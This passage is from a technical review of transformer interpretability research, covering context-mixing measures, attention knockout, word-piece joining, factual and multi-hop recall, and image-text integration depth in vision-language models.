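| Lengths, with the actual residual | 22.3 | 2.0–65.7 | 19.6 |
| Lengths, with residual and normalisation | 18.8 | 1.3–61.3 | 16.2 |

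Estimates of how much each position in BERT takes from the others range from 97% to 19%, depending on what the measure includes. Including the residual vectors lowers the estimate most, because they are much longer than the attention outputs. Rollout's assumption that the residual and attention contribute equally is therefore very inaccurate for these models.

A low mixing ratio in each layer can still add up to heavy mixing over the whole stack. If each of 12 layers kept 81.2% of a position's vector, about 8% of the original would remain, compared with only 0.03% at rollout's 48.6% mixing per layer. These figures are rough, because vector lengths do not add like shares. The ratio was higher in models with fewer layers (37% in BERT-tiny against 15% in BERT-large), as one would expect if deeper models spread the mixing over more layers. It also varied by layer and position, with BERT mixing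 relatively large amounts of context into masked words in its middle and later layers.

Kobayashi and colleagues left out the feed-forward block, which can enlarge the part of a vector that came from another position. *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps* (2023) extends the norm-based method to this block. In one example, with the prompt "Tokyo is the capital of" and a masked word, the feed-forward block in BERT's layer 12 amplifies the contribution of "Tokyo" to the masked position. In another, the block in layer 3 of GPT-2 small, a decoder, amplifies the contribution of "rather" to "than".

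### Contributions that cancel out

Measuring shares by length ignores direction. Suppose three sources contribute $(1,5)$, $(1,-5)$ and $(2,0)$, so that the output is $(4,0)$. By length, the first two have shares of 42% each and the third has 16%, even though the second coordinates of the first two cancel and the third source supplies half of the output.

Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, proposed a measure called ALTI that looks at how close each contribution lies to the output. Write $T_i(x_j)$ for what source $j$ contributes to the output $y_i$ of the attention block, after the residual connection and normalisation. Then

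$$c_{ij} = \frac{\max\left(0,\; \lVert y_i\rVert_1 - \lVert y_i - T_i(x_j)\rVert_1\right)}{\sum_k \max\left(0,\; \lVert y_i\rVert_1 - \lVert y_i - T_i(x_k)\rVert_1\right)}$$

The subscript 1 means that distances are sums of absolute differences, which limits the influence of the few coordinates with very large values in these models. ALTI then multiplies the resulting matrices across layers, as rollout does. It omits the feed-forward block and the classifier on top of the model.

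In the example, ALTI assigns 100% to the third source and nothing to the other two, because they lie further from the output than zero does. That is also too extreme, since those two together supply half of the output. Still, using distances instead of lengths helped in practice. Ferrando and colleagues deleted the tokens that each method ranked highest and measured how far the model's confidence fell. For BERT on short film reviews, the drop was 0.074 with rollout, 0.223 with the best gradient method and 0.317 with ALTI. Switching from lengths to distances, with the same kind of norm, increased the drop from 0.134 to 0.300.

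### Removing one value at a time

Value Zeroing, which *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) introduced, doesn't split the output into parts. It sets the value vector of token $j$ to zero in one layer, recomputes that layer, and compares the new output at position $i$ with the original:

$$C_{ij} = 1 - \cos\left(\tilde{x}_i^{\neg j},\; \tilde{x}_i\right)$$

The queries and keys stay the same, so the attention weights do too. The comparison uses the output of the whole layer, so it includes the effects of the residual connection, normalisation and the feed-forward block. It leaves out token $j$'s effect on the attention weights and anything that later layers do.

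The scores can be used to rank sources, but they are poor estimates of each source's share. In the three-token example, we assume the tokens' vectors are at right angles and ignore normalisation and the feed-forward block. Zeroing token 1's value in layer 2 then moves token 3's vector by a cosine distance of 0.103, and zeroing token 2's moves it by 0.011. The attention weights have a ratio of three to one, but these distances have a ratio of about nine to one because cosine distance grows roughly with the square of a small change. If token 1's value is scaled to a tenth of its size, its score falls to 0.001.

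### Tests on grammatical agreement

No one knows the true amount of mixing in a trained model, so researchers test these measures on sentences in which one word, the cue, determines the correct form of another, the target. In "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne", only "pictures" shows that the verb must be "do" rather than "does". *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* uses 4,276 such examples, with the target masked. BERT chooses correctly 96% of the time, so it must be using the cue. Raw attention gave the cue less weight than random scores did, while Value Zeroing gave it more weight than the other mixing measures did in every layer. A weakness of this test is that it rewards high scores in all layers, although the model may need to use information from the cue only once.

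A second test correlated each measure's score for the cue at each layer with how easily a probe could tell singular from plural at the masked position. For the original BERT, the correlation was 0.10 for raw attention, 0.52 for the 2020 norm-based measure, 0.12 for the version with residual and normalisation, and 0.65 for Value Zeroing. Including more of the layer didn't always improve the fit. There are only 12 layers, and the probe's success rises with depth almost throughout, so any measure that also rises will do well. A version of BERT with extra training on the task provides better evidence, because both the probe's success and the cue's score jumped at layers 4 and 9.

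A third test blanked out tokens. Value Zeroing again had the highest correlation, but it was just 0.26, or 0.31 after the extra training. ALTI had 0.17 and 0.19. Rollout of raw attention had −0.10 and −0.07, though it had reached 0.71 in Abnar and Zuidema's small model, so a measure that works in one model can fail in another. In both the ALTI and the Value Zeroing papers, the new method did best on tests that its own developers chose.

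The Value Zeroing paper also disputes the low mixing ratios reported by Kobayashi and colleagues. It argues that the residual connection dominates the ratio, and that the vector this connection preserves already contains context from earlier layers. Both points are compatible with the figures, because the ratio measures only the context added in one layer, and the total accumulated since the input can be far larger.

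### Homophones in speech models

Spoken French offers a cleaner test. "Livre" (book) and "livres" (books) sound the same, so a system that transcribes "Elle a perdu les livres" has to take the plural from the cue word "les". Mohebbi, Chrupała and colleagues, the four researchers behind Value Zeroing, used such homophones in a second study, *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers* (2023). They collected 1,000 recordings that every model in the study transcribed correctly, and measured how much the cue word contributed to the ambiguous one. A word covered 19 positions on average, so they zeroed the values at all of its positions together.

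In XLSR-53, a 24-layer encoder, the cue's contribution peaked at layers 10, 12 and 15 (relative depths 0.42, 0.50 and 0.63). The contribution was low and flat in the same network with random weights, so the peaks come from training. A probe that distinguishes singular from plural also improved sharply around layer 10.

Whisper joins a speech encoder to a text decoder. Its medium-sized encoder also has 24 layers, but the cue contributed little there, apart from slight rises at layers 19–21 and 23–24. The decoder took the plural mainly from the word "les" that it had already written. Mohebbi and colleagues confirmed this by altering the input. Silencing the cue in the recording hardly changed Whisper's confidence in the right spelling, but blanking the written cue lowered it considerably. In the encoder-only models, silencing the cue caused a large drop.

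Given the same spoken sentence, two encoders of equal depth can thus combine the same pair of words at different depths, or the combining can happen mostly in another part of the system. A profile of Whisper's encoder alone would not have shown where Whisper computes the agreement.

### Decoders and the pull of the first token

Almost all of these numbers come from studies of encoders published between 2020 and 2023. Most language models today are decoders, and Abnar and Zuidema had already warned that a decoder's causal mask would bias rollout toward early tokens. In the three-token example, this happens because token 1 attends only to itself, so nothing dilutes it, and it has more paths to later positions than any other token. Passing the result through the same two layers again raises token 1's share of token 3 from 0.385 to 0.616, and with further repetition the share approaches 1.

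Rollout performed poorly in an early attempt to use it on a generative model. *AtMan* (2023), which proposes a rival method based on manipulating attention, tested how well both methods picked out the relevant words in a question-answering dataset. Rollout had a mean average precision of 23.1, against 73.7 for AtMan. With images, most of rollout's attention fell on the last two patches, perhaps because of the mask.

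More recent work tries to explain the bias. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) shows mathematically that causal masking favours earlier positions in deep networks, and that position encodings which favour nearby tokens only partly offset this. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) reports that its rollouts, averaged over a body of text, closely match the influence of tokens as measured by gradients and by blanking tokens out. These rollouts did much better than ones with no residual connection or a fixed one, which fits the finding in BERT that the weak point is fixing the residual connection's share at half. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) objects that rollout and other attention-based methods do not measure a token's actual influence on the prediction. Agreement averaged over many texts doesn't settle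 that objection for a single prompt, where the question is whether "shirt" mattered more than "man".

The shape of a rollout curve is a further problem for anyone looking for phases. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, use the Dobrushin coefficient to measure how much the rows of a rollout matrix differ. The coefficient is half the largest total difference between any two rows. In the three-token example it falls from 0.90 after one layer to 0.64 after two and 0.41 after four. Multiplying by another such matrix can never raise it, so by this measure positions can never become less alike. Biccari and colleagues saw the same decline in models trained to predict a person's age from blood chemistry and similar data, and they warn that it is not in itself evidence of learning.

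Under a causal mask, the share that a token keeps of itself in rollout is the product of its diagonal entries (0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 for token 3), so estimated mixing can never fall with depth. A model could cancel borrowed content in its late layers and rollout would not show it. Value Zeroing and the norm-based ratio start afresh at each layer, so they can rise and fall. *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?* (2024) applies Value Zeroing to decoders as well as encoders, on texts with several cue words. (The entropy of the attention weights, another score for mixing, measures only how widely a position spreads its attention.)

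### Which positions a token can draw on

A token can only have information from the positions that the causal mask leaves open to it, which *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) calls its receptive field. A single layer is enough to reach all of them, since each gets a positive attention weight. In the shirt prompt, position 601 receives something from all 576 patches in layer 1, but this could be far too little to reveal a colour.

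Yu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *InfoFlow*, propose a stricter account, which tracks the input positions whose content remains accessible at each position and layer. They call this the information set, $I(t,\ell)$ for position $t$ after layer $\ell$. It starts as $\{t\}$, and attention can enlarge it in three ways. A head can retrieve from the position with the highest attention score, which adds that position's set:

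$$I(t,\ell+1) \subseteq I(t,\ell) \cup \bigcup_{h} I(s_h(t),\ell)$$

Here $s_h(t)$ is the position that scores highest for head $h$. A head can also use position encodings to collect from fixed positions, such as the first three tokens, or average over the whole sequence, in which case the set contains every position.

Large sets of tokens require many parameters, because a feed-forward block has to separate what attention has added together. To pack $T_0$ tokens of $d$ numbers each into a vector of $n$ numbers and recover them with error $\varepsilon$, the network needs parameters in a number that grows like $\varepsilon^{\,1 - T_0 d/n}$. With $d = 3$ and $n = 6$, halving the error multiplies the number of parameters by 2 for four tokens, 8 for eight tokens and 512 for twenty. Yu and colleagues also prove that a softmax head cannot efficiently retrieve the token with the second-highest score,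 or any lower one.

In the three-token example with one head, the retrieval rule gives token 3 the set $\{2,3\}$ after layer 1, since its largest weight is on token 2. In layer 2 its largest weight is on token 1, and the set becomes $\{1,2,3\}$. The mask alone puts all three tokens within reach after layer 1, when rollout gives token 1 a share of 0.1. Shrinking token 1's value to a tenth cuts its length-weighted share after layer 2 to about 5%, but changes neither the mask's reach nor the information set. Conversely, a head that spreads its weight evenly over 500 patches may mix a great deal into a position, but a later block could easily recover only the patches' average and hardly any of the individual patches.

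InfoFlow also bears on how many layers are needed to combine inputs. One test problem is to find the smallest value of a function over all pairs of tokens. Two layers with one head each can do this with a number of parameters that grows only like $1/\varepsilon$, because the first layer finds the best partner for each token and the second picks the best pair. With a single layer, the exponent on $1/\varepsilon$ grows with the length of the sequence. In another experiment, the target was a sum of $D$ such pairwise searches over 64 tokens. Two-layer models with $D$ heads in each layer reached a normalised error of around $10^{-5}$, and removing one head from either layer raised it to between $10^{-3}$ and $10^{-2}$. When the task required comparing three tokens at once, the error exceeded 0.85 at 16 tokens for all three model sizes that Yu and colleagues tried.

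These are small networks on artificial tasks, and the equations have no causal mask. Yu and colleagues do not claim that their three ways of moving information are the only ones, and they say the relevance to real transformers needs further validation.

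## Tracing when text positions pass information to one another

Attention knockout directly tests whether the model's answer depends on what one position takes from another, which mixing scores don't establish. It blocks attention between chosen positions. By repeating this at successively higher layers, researchers can find roughly when the information passes between them.

### How attention knockout works

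Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, used the method to study how models complete prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". They call the name the subject and all the other words the relation. They tested GPT-2 (the 48-layer version) and GPT-J (28 layers), each on about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly.

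1. Run the prompt normally and record the probability $p$ of the model's answer.
2. Choose the position that receives information (here the last one) and the source positions to cut off, such as the subject.
3. Choose a window of neighbouring layers. In every head of these layers, block the chosen links by adding $-\infty$ to their scores, as the causal mask does for later tokens.
4. Run the prompt again and record the new probability $p'$ of the same answer.
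5. Compute the relative change $(p'-p)/p$, then move the window and repeat.

For example, if the probability falls from 0.5 to 0.2, the relative change is −60%. The window covers nine layers in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J, slightly less than a fifth of each model. A window centred on layer 24 of GPT-2 runs from layer 20 to layer 28, so the curve shows where a transfer happens only to within several layers.

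The cut removes only direct links. "Beats Music" can still influence the last position through "owned", if "owned" has received information from it. The cut also increases the remaining weights, because they still have to sum to 1. In the three-token example, token 3 has weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 in layer 2. Cutting its link to token 1 changes these to 0, 0.5 and 0.5, so token 3 takes two and a half times as much from each remaining source. Value Zeroing doesn't have this side effect, since it leaves the weights unchanged.

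### Reading the result of a cut

A large drop shows that the model's answers to these prompts depended on links in that window, but not what information the links carried. Part of the drop may also be an artifact, because cutting links can produce vectors unlike any the later layers received in training.

Geva and colleagues found that cutting the last position off from position 1 usually lowered the probability of the answer substantially, whichever token was there. Position 1 is the usual attention sink, so the cut probably forces a lot of idle attention onto other tokens. When they repeated the experiment without cutting links to position 1, the largest drop in the answer's probability from cutting off the subject shrank from 60% to 40%. In layers 5–20 of GPT-J, the drop from cutting off the relation shrank from about 20% to less than 5%. The main peaks remained, but anyone relying on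 the first experiment alone would have overestimated both the size of the effect and the number of layers involved.

The absence of a drop is harder to interpret. The model may never have used the information, or it may have another route to the answer, as in deletion experiments. The information may also have crossed before the cut began, so a flat curve in the upper layers doesn't show that the source was unused. Or several layers may share the transfer, so that no single one is essential. In GPT-2, for example, cutting off the relation words had no noticeable effect with a window of one layer, but it did with wider windows.

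Many of the later studies also use activation patching, which copies a vector from one run of the model into another and checks whether the output changes accordingly. The model itself produced the copied vector, but the vector may be inconsistent with the other activations in the second run.

### Joining word pieces

Researchers often call the joining of word pieces detokenization. The GPT-2 tokenizer splits "sapiens" into "sap" and "iens", for example. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) describes this joining as a core process in language models. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) found a sign of it in Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, where information about the individual tokens seems to disappear in the early layers at the last token of a split word or a name. Given the injectivity theorem, that information is almost surely still present but harder to read.

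Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, studied the first attention layer of the 12-layer GPT-2 without running any text through it. In that layer, each position's vector is a token embedding $e$ plus a position embedding $p$. The attention score of position $i$ for position $j$, before scaling, is therefore

$$s_{ij} = \frac{(e_i+p_i)\,W\,(e_j+p_j)^{\top}}{\sigma_i\,\sigma_j} + \frac{b\,(e_j+p_j)^{\top}}{\sigma_j}$$

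Here $W$ combines the query and key matrices of one head, $b$ comes from the query's constant term, and $\sigma$ is the divisor used in normalisation. Multiplying out gives six terms. The term with $e_i W e_j^{\top}$ depends only on the identities of the two tokens. Kamoda and colleagues computed it for "iens" against all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary, and "sap" had the highest score in two of the twelve heads. In head 7, one of those two, high scores also tended to go to pairs that often occur together in real text, with an AUROC of 0.88 (a ranking score for which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Two of the other terms depend only on position, and together they give higher scores to nearby tokens. Head 7 therefore gives more attention to tokens that are both close and likely to belong to the same word.

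Only an intervention can show whether the model uses what the head finds. The analysis also does not explain how the model ignores the preceding token when the current one is already a whole word.

In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) took English words that Llama 2 7B normally receives as one token, split them artificially, and checked whether the vector at the last piece came to resemble the vector for the whole word by layer 30 of 32. Splitting "poor" into "po" + "or" still recovers the word, with a cosine similarity of 0.91, but splitting "error" into "err" + "or" does not (0.48). Since both end in "or", any difference between them must come from the first piece. Across 6,409 such pairs, copying the attention output at the shared last piece from the successful run into the failed one, in layer 1 alone (the second layer, counting from 0), closed an average of 53%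 of the gap between them. The same operation on ordinary phrases, such as "the cat" and "a cat", closed only 6%.

The next test used pairs that share the first piece, such as "fo" + "lder" and "fo" + "od". Copying the attention output now closed 1% of the gap, and copying the feed-forward block's output closed 53%. Attention passes along the first piece and the feed-forward block combines it with the second, so here transfer and combination happen within one layer.

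Words with more pieces take more layers. Two-piece words had closed 80% of the gap by layer 2, and six-piece words by layer 6. Each middle piece passes information along within a window of two or three layers, which starts about one layer later for each successive position. The middle pieces also serve as backup routes for one another. In five-piece words, corrupting all of them together did 1.6 times the total damage of corrupting them one at a time.

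Among twelve models, those with rotary position encoding, which makes attention depend on the distance between tokens, needed one to five layers, while those with learned position embeddings needed five to ten. GPT-2 has learned embeddings, so its first layer, which Kamoda and colleagues analysed, probably does only part of the processing. Busigin and Pinter's test excludes rare words and most names because they have no single-token form.

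### Recalling a fact about a named subject

In the "Beats Music" prompts, Geva and colleagues found that cutting the last position off from the relation words lowered the probability of the answer by 35–45%, mostly in the earlier layers. Cutting it off from the subject lowered the probability by up to 60%, in the middle and upper layers. The last position therefore seems to take in information from the relation words before it takes in information from the subject.

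Before that second transfer, the subject's vector changes considerably. Geva and colleagues applied the output map to the last subject token and compared the 50 highest-scoring words with Wikipedia passages about the subject. For "Iron Man", the top words at layer 40 of GPT-2 included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". Across all subjects, the share of related words rose with depth to nearly 50%. Zeroing ten consecutive feed-forward blocks in the early layers reduced this share by about 88%, while zeroing attention reduced it by less than 30%. The model thus retrieves many associated words from its weights at the subject's position before most of them are needed.

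Attention then appears to pick out the correct answer. In 68% of the GPT-2 prompts, the attention output at the last position had the answer as its top word in at least one layer, compared with 31% for the feed-forward blocks. The answer had ranked about 1,000th on average at the subject's position, so the heads do more than copy the leading word. Some heads seem to store the fact themselves, since for 30% of these extractions, a head's value and output matrices already linked the subject to the answer. These heads were mostly in layers 24–45. Both findings depend on applying the output map to intermediate vectors or weights, which is only an approximation.

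Later studies have supported the transfer from subject to last position more consistently than the other steps. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025) adapted the cuts to Mamba, which uses a running state instead of standard attention. The probability of the correct token again fell most noticeably when the last position lost access to the subject in the late-middle layers. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) repeated the experiment in English and other languages, with a narrower definition of the relation words. It reports transfer from both the relation and the subject in layers 10–20, which leaves open whether the relation comes first.

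The role of the feed-forward blocks varies more. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that in Qwen-based models, early attention at the last subject token contributes more to recall than the feed-forward blocks there. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) examined questions with several correct answers. According to that paper, attention carries the subject to the last position in the middle layers, and in the late layers feed-forward blocks at that position help produce the answer. If so, some models finish combining the information after the transfer, and they do it in feed-forward blocks rather than in the kind of component that Geva and colleagues emphasised.

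### Gathering examples at their label words

A prompt can also demonstrate a task with examples, such as a few reviews each followed by "Positive" or "Negative", and then a new review without a label. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Label Words are Anchors* that information about the examples gathers at the label words in shallow layers and passes from there to the last position in deep layers.

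They tested the first half of this in GPT2-XL (the same 48-layer model) and GPT-J by preventing the label words from attending to anything before them. This changed the models' answers considerably when done in the first five layers, but had almost no effect in the last five. Isolating the same number of random words also had almost no effect, which makes it unlikely that general damage to the model explains the change, assuming label words are no more sensitive to such cuts than other words.

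The evidence for the second half is partly correlational. In deep layers, attention from the last position to each label word predicted the model's choice with an AUROC of about 0.8. Wang and colleagues also replaced the examples with stored vectors for just the label words and the formatting (words such as "Review:"). GPT-J's average accuracy over four tasks fell only from 56.8% to 55.6%, but it fell to 31.5% when the stored vectors were for random other words instead of the labels. The label positions evidently hold most of what GPT-J needs from the examples, although GPT-J isn't very good at these tasks even with the full examples.

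*Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025) found a similar sequence in Gemma-2 2B on five tasks. The model first builds a representation of each example in its context, then pools these representations to make its prediction.

In more recent models, the gathering happens later than it appeared to in GPT2-XL. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) used invented labels such as "foo" and "bar", so that the model had to learn their meaning from the prompt. In the 36-layer Qwen3-4B, about twenty heads in layers 10–23 write the class of each sentence into the label that follows it. Heads in layers 21–29 then compare the new sentence's class with those stored at the labels and copy the matching label. In the 28-layer Llama-3.2-3B, the stored class matters in layers 7–20 and hardly at all before or after.

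Gao and Gao located the class information by patching. Replacing one example's sentence with a sentence of the opposite class shifted the model's preference by 2.87 nats (units of log-probability). Copying just the keys at the label positions in layers 21–29 reproduced 2.35 nats of that shift. A different sentence of the same class shifted the preference by only 0.08 nats, so the effect depends on the class rather than the wording.

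The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The main test in *Label Words are Anchors* compared the first five layers with the last five, so it would not have shown a transfer in the middle layers. Isolating a label word in the first layers may also remove something that the later gathering of information depends on, such as the fact that the word is a label. The tests also used different models, and no one has run both on the same one.

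Gao and Gao also show that knocking out only a few heads can wrongly suggest that they don't matter. Knocking out six of the heads that write the class did no more damage than knocking out six random heads from the same layers, even though the top twenty of these heads together carried 64–92% of the effect.

### Chaining two facts

To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to get from the song to John Lennon, whom the prompt never mentions, and from him to Yoko Ono. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) studied such prompts in six models, after excluding prompts that a model could answer from a shortcut such as "The spouse of Imagine is".

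To find Lennon, they used Patchscopes, a method that copies a vector into a separate prompt and checks whether the model then names the person the vector represents. They applied it at "Imagine" and at the last position, and also cut the links between the two positions, seven layers at a time. The table gives the mean layer at which each step first became visible in correctly answered questions, with relative depth in brackets.

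| Model (layers) | Lennon readable at "Imagine" | Information passes to last position | Ono readable at last position |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B (32) | 8.9 (0.28) | 12.8 (0.40) | 16.2 (0.51) |
| LLaMA 2 13B (40) | 7.7 (0.19) | 15.5 (0.39) | 16.9 (0.42) |
| LLaMA 3 8B (32) | 8.9 (0.28) | 10.2 (0.32) | 13.5 (0.42) |
| LLaMA 3 70B (80) | 27.1 (0.34) | 29.1 (0.36) | 30.7 (0.38) |
| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 5.4 (0.17) | 11.9 (0.37) | 14.1 (0.44) |
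| Pythia 12B (36) | 5.0 (0.14) | 11.2 (0.31) | 13.5 (0.38) |

The steps come in the expected order in all six models. But the middle column counts a detection by either the knockout or one of two decoding methods, so it is weaker evidence than a knockout alone. Patchscopes detected Lennon at "Imagine" in only 46–75% of the correctly answered questions. It sometimes detected him at the last position too, but in three of the LLaMA models the average layer for this was later than the average layer for Ono. Those averages come from different sets of questions, so they neither refute nor support the sequence.

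Biran and colleagues suspected that models fail when they compute "Lennon" too late, because the upper layers may lack the information needed for the second step. In four of the six models, "Lennon" became readable later in failed questions than in correctly answered ones, but in the other two it became readable slightly earlier. They then took a vector from a later layer, inserted it at the same position in an earlier layer and ran the rest of the model. For 32–66% of the failures, at least one choice of layers produced the right answer. A 32-layer model offers up to 496 such choices, so these percentages measure success when the best choice is picked with hindsight.

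Studies of models trained specifically for the task support this sequence. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) found that shallower layers handle the earlier facts in a chain and deeper layers handle the later ones, and that all the intermediate entities can be read at the last position. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) places the change from the first fact to the second at layer 5 of the model it examined.

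Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, found that this order doesn't always hold in longer chains. They applied Patchscopes to GPT-J and Llama 3 8B on questions with up to four steps. In two-step questions, the intermediate entity still became readable before the answer. In four-step questions, Llama 3's final answer became readable at the last position at layer 4.2 on average, before the first intermediate entity became readable at the subject, at layer 5.6 on average. They propose that the shallow layers recall many associated facts at once and that later attention selects among them. Finding the answer readable at layer 4 doesn't establish that the model has worked out the chain by then, since an association between the question's words and the answer would give the same result.

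### Comparing the depths

These four kinds of combination do not all happen at the same depth. The clearest comparison is in Llama 2 7B, which two of the studies used. The model joins words split into two pieces around layers 1–2 of 32. In two-fact questions, information reaches the last position at about layer 13, and the answer becomes readable at about layer 16. The two studies used different methods, but the difference in depth is far larger than any uncertainty from window sizes or how layers are counted.

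| Combination | Model | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|
| Two word pieces | Llama 2 7B | 0.06–0.09 |
| Six word pieces | Llama 2 7B | up to 0.22 |
| First of two facts | Llama 2 7B | about 0.28 |
| Second of two facts | Llama 2 7B | about 0.51 |
| Example's class written at its label | Qwen3-4B | 0.31–0.67 |
| Label read by the last position | Qwen3-4B | 0.61–0.83 |
| Heads that store a subject's fact | GPT-2 (48 layers) | mostly 0.50–0.94 |

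Part of the order follows from the tasks. A model has to assemble "Beats Music" from its tokens before it can retrieve facts about the company, and it has to retrieve them before the last position can select one. A task with more dependent steps will usually finish in later layers, unless the model finds a shortcut, as it may in the four-step questions. However, the layer ranges overlap, and gathering examples at their labels alone takes up about a third of Qwen3-4B's layers. A layer number for integration therefore means little without the inputs, model and step it refers to. The same applies to inputs from different modalities, which Zhang and colleagues studied by cutting the links between image patches and text.

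## Where image and text are combined in vision-language models

### Two transfers from image to question

In the shirt prompt, the colour could reach the last position through the question or directly from the patches. Zhang and colleagues tested both routes, mainly in the 40-layer LLaVA-1.5-13B, by cutting attention links in windows of nine layers. They used six types of question about photographs, such as "What was used to make the door, wood or metal?", and chose questions that the models nearly always answer correctly.

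The results favour the route through the question. Blocking the last position from the question in the middle layers lowered the probability of the correct answer by up to about 30% when the model had to choose between two attributes. Blocking the last position from the image made little difference for any question type, though it had a slight effect on open questions about attributes.

Blocking the question from the image at either of two depths lowered the probability of the answer. With windows centred on layers 0–4, the average drop was about 60%. A second drop, around layer 10, averaged about 21% for four of the question types and was smaller for questions that compare two objects or ask whether either is present. Zhang and colleagues then separated the patches that show the objects mentioned in the question from the others. Blocking the other patches accounted for most of the early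 drop, and blocking the object patches accounted for most of the drop near layer 10. They conclude that LLaVA first combines the question with general information about the image and later adds the details relevant to the question.

The drop near layer 10 is easier to interpret because it depends on the patches that matter for the answer. The early drop may be partly an artifact, because cutting off the background usually removes far more links than cutting off one object. The attention that went to the background also has to shift to other positions, as when Geva and colleagues cut links to position 1. The early drop varies by model, too; in LLaVA-1.5-7B, less information came from the background patches at this stage.

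The logit lens can decode the answer soon after these transfers. At the last position, the probability of the lowercase answer rises from near zero to between 20% and 70% around the middle layers. In the higher layers, the capitalised form replaces it. For the shirt prompt, this would mean that LLaVA represents the answer as "yellow" about halfway through its layers and uses some of the remaining layers to change it to "Yellow".

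### Descriptions take details directly from the image

A model may use the image differently when it gives a longer answer. In *What's in the Image?*, Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024) asked InternVL2-76B to describe 80 photographs. After each cut, another language model listed the objects in the new description and compared them with those in the original. The F1 score is 1 if the lists match and 0 if they share no objects. Even descriptions from an almost intact model score only about 0.8, because the judging model doesn't always identify objects consistently.

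When Kaduri and colleagues blocked the generated words from attending to the image in every layer, the score fell to 0.4. The descriptions still named the main objects but omitted details such as a bagel or a tube of toothpaste. The instruction's positions must therefore hold a rough summary of the image, although the instruction is the same for every image. When the instruction was blocked from attending to the image instead, the score fell to zero. The model replied that it could not see images, even though the generated words could still attend to every image patch. One possible explanation is that the instruction's positions also carry the information that there is an image to describe.

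It was clearer which layers the transfer depends on. When the model had access to the image only in layers 20–40, about a quarter of its layers, it scored 0.75–0.81, close to the intact model's scores. Cutting off the image after layer 40 had little effect. The generated words also attend heavily to the image in layers 0–5, but the model evidently doesn't need that attention. In the middle layers, attention from a word that names an object peaks on or next to that object in almost 73% of cases.

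InternVL2 thus seems to draw details directly from the image patches as it generates text, whereas LLaVA's one-word answers depend mostly on image information already held in the question tokens. In both studies, specific details are transferred about a quarter of the way through the layers or somewhat later.

### Skipping layers for the image alone

Palacios and colleagues compared several models on the same tasks and with the same cuts, so their study gives the best evidence on how much the depth varies between models. Their main comparison covers LLaVA-1.5-7B (32 layers), LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B (36 layers) and InternVL2-8B (32 layers), using 2,000 examples from each of six benchmarks. LLaVA-1.5-13B, the 8-billion-parameter OneVision and Cambrian-8B gave similar results.

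They combined attention knockout with a stronger intervention called layer skipping. If layers 6 to 10 are skipped, the image vectors that enter layer 6 go unchanged into layer 11, so the patches exchange no information in between and pass through no feed-forward blocks. The text positions go through all the layers as usual, but they can't attend to the image in layers 6 to 10. Attention knockout only blocks the text from attending to the image, and the image vectors are still updated as usual.

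Comparing the two results distinguishes processing within the image from transfer to the text. If both interventions do the same damage, the loss of transfer is enough to explain it. If skipping does damage and knockout doesn't, those layers are needed to process the image vectors but not to transfer information from them to the text.

Palacios and colleagues applied both interventions to windows of five layers, and also to progressively longer stretches starting from the first layer. They scaled performance so that 1 is the intact model and 0 is the same model without image information in any layer. The results of skipping were as follows:

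- Skipping the first six layers left performance above 90% in all three models.
- Performance fell to the level without an image only after about half of the layers had been skipped.
- The most damaging five-layer windows were near layer 8 in LLaVA, layer 16 in OneVision and layer 12 in InternVL2, which correspond to relative depths of 0.25, 0.44 and 0.38.
- Windows at the very beginning or end of the stack had no effect.

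In OneVision, knockout in layers 6 to 12 was harmless, but skipping these layers greatly reduced performance. The image comes before the question, so the image positions can't be using the question. They must be exchanging information among themselves or retrieving something from the weights. However, skipping also means that layer 13 receives vectors in the form layer 6 normally receives, and this mismatch could reduce performance even if the skipped layers added nothing useful.

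In LLaVA the two curves nearly coincide, and Palacios and colleagues conclude that the model processes the image and transfers information from it to the text at the same time. The curves could also nearly coincide if LLaVA's language model did little essential processing of the image on its own, which seems possible because the image patches have already been through a 24-layer encoder.

The harmless early windows appear to contradict the 60% drop that Zhang and colleagues found in LLaVA's earliest layers. Some of the conflict arises because Zhang and colleagues recorded the probability of the correct answer, while Palacios and colleagues recorded benchmark scores. A fall in probability from 0.9 to 0.36 is a 60% drop, but the answer may still be the most likely one and count as correct. The main LLaVA results also come from versions of different sizes, and Zhang and colleagues had already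 found a weaker early transfer in the 7-billion-parameter version. The two studies agree near a relative depth of 0.25.

### Why text depends on the early layers

Skipping early layers has a very different effect on tasks without images. When Palacios and colleagues removed just a few early layers, performance on six language benchmarks fell almost to chance. The models could lose small groups of layers without much harm only in the second half of the stack.

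Much of the explanation is that Llama 2 7B, the model from which LLaVA's Vicuna derives, joins word pieces in its early layers. Without those layers, the later ones receive fragments of words. An image patch has no such fragments to join, and the encoder has already combined it with its surroundings. Palacios and colleagues therefore argue that the image largely bypasses the early language processing and combines with the text in the middle layers, where the meaning of the words is already available.

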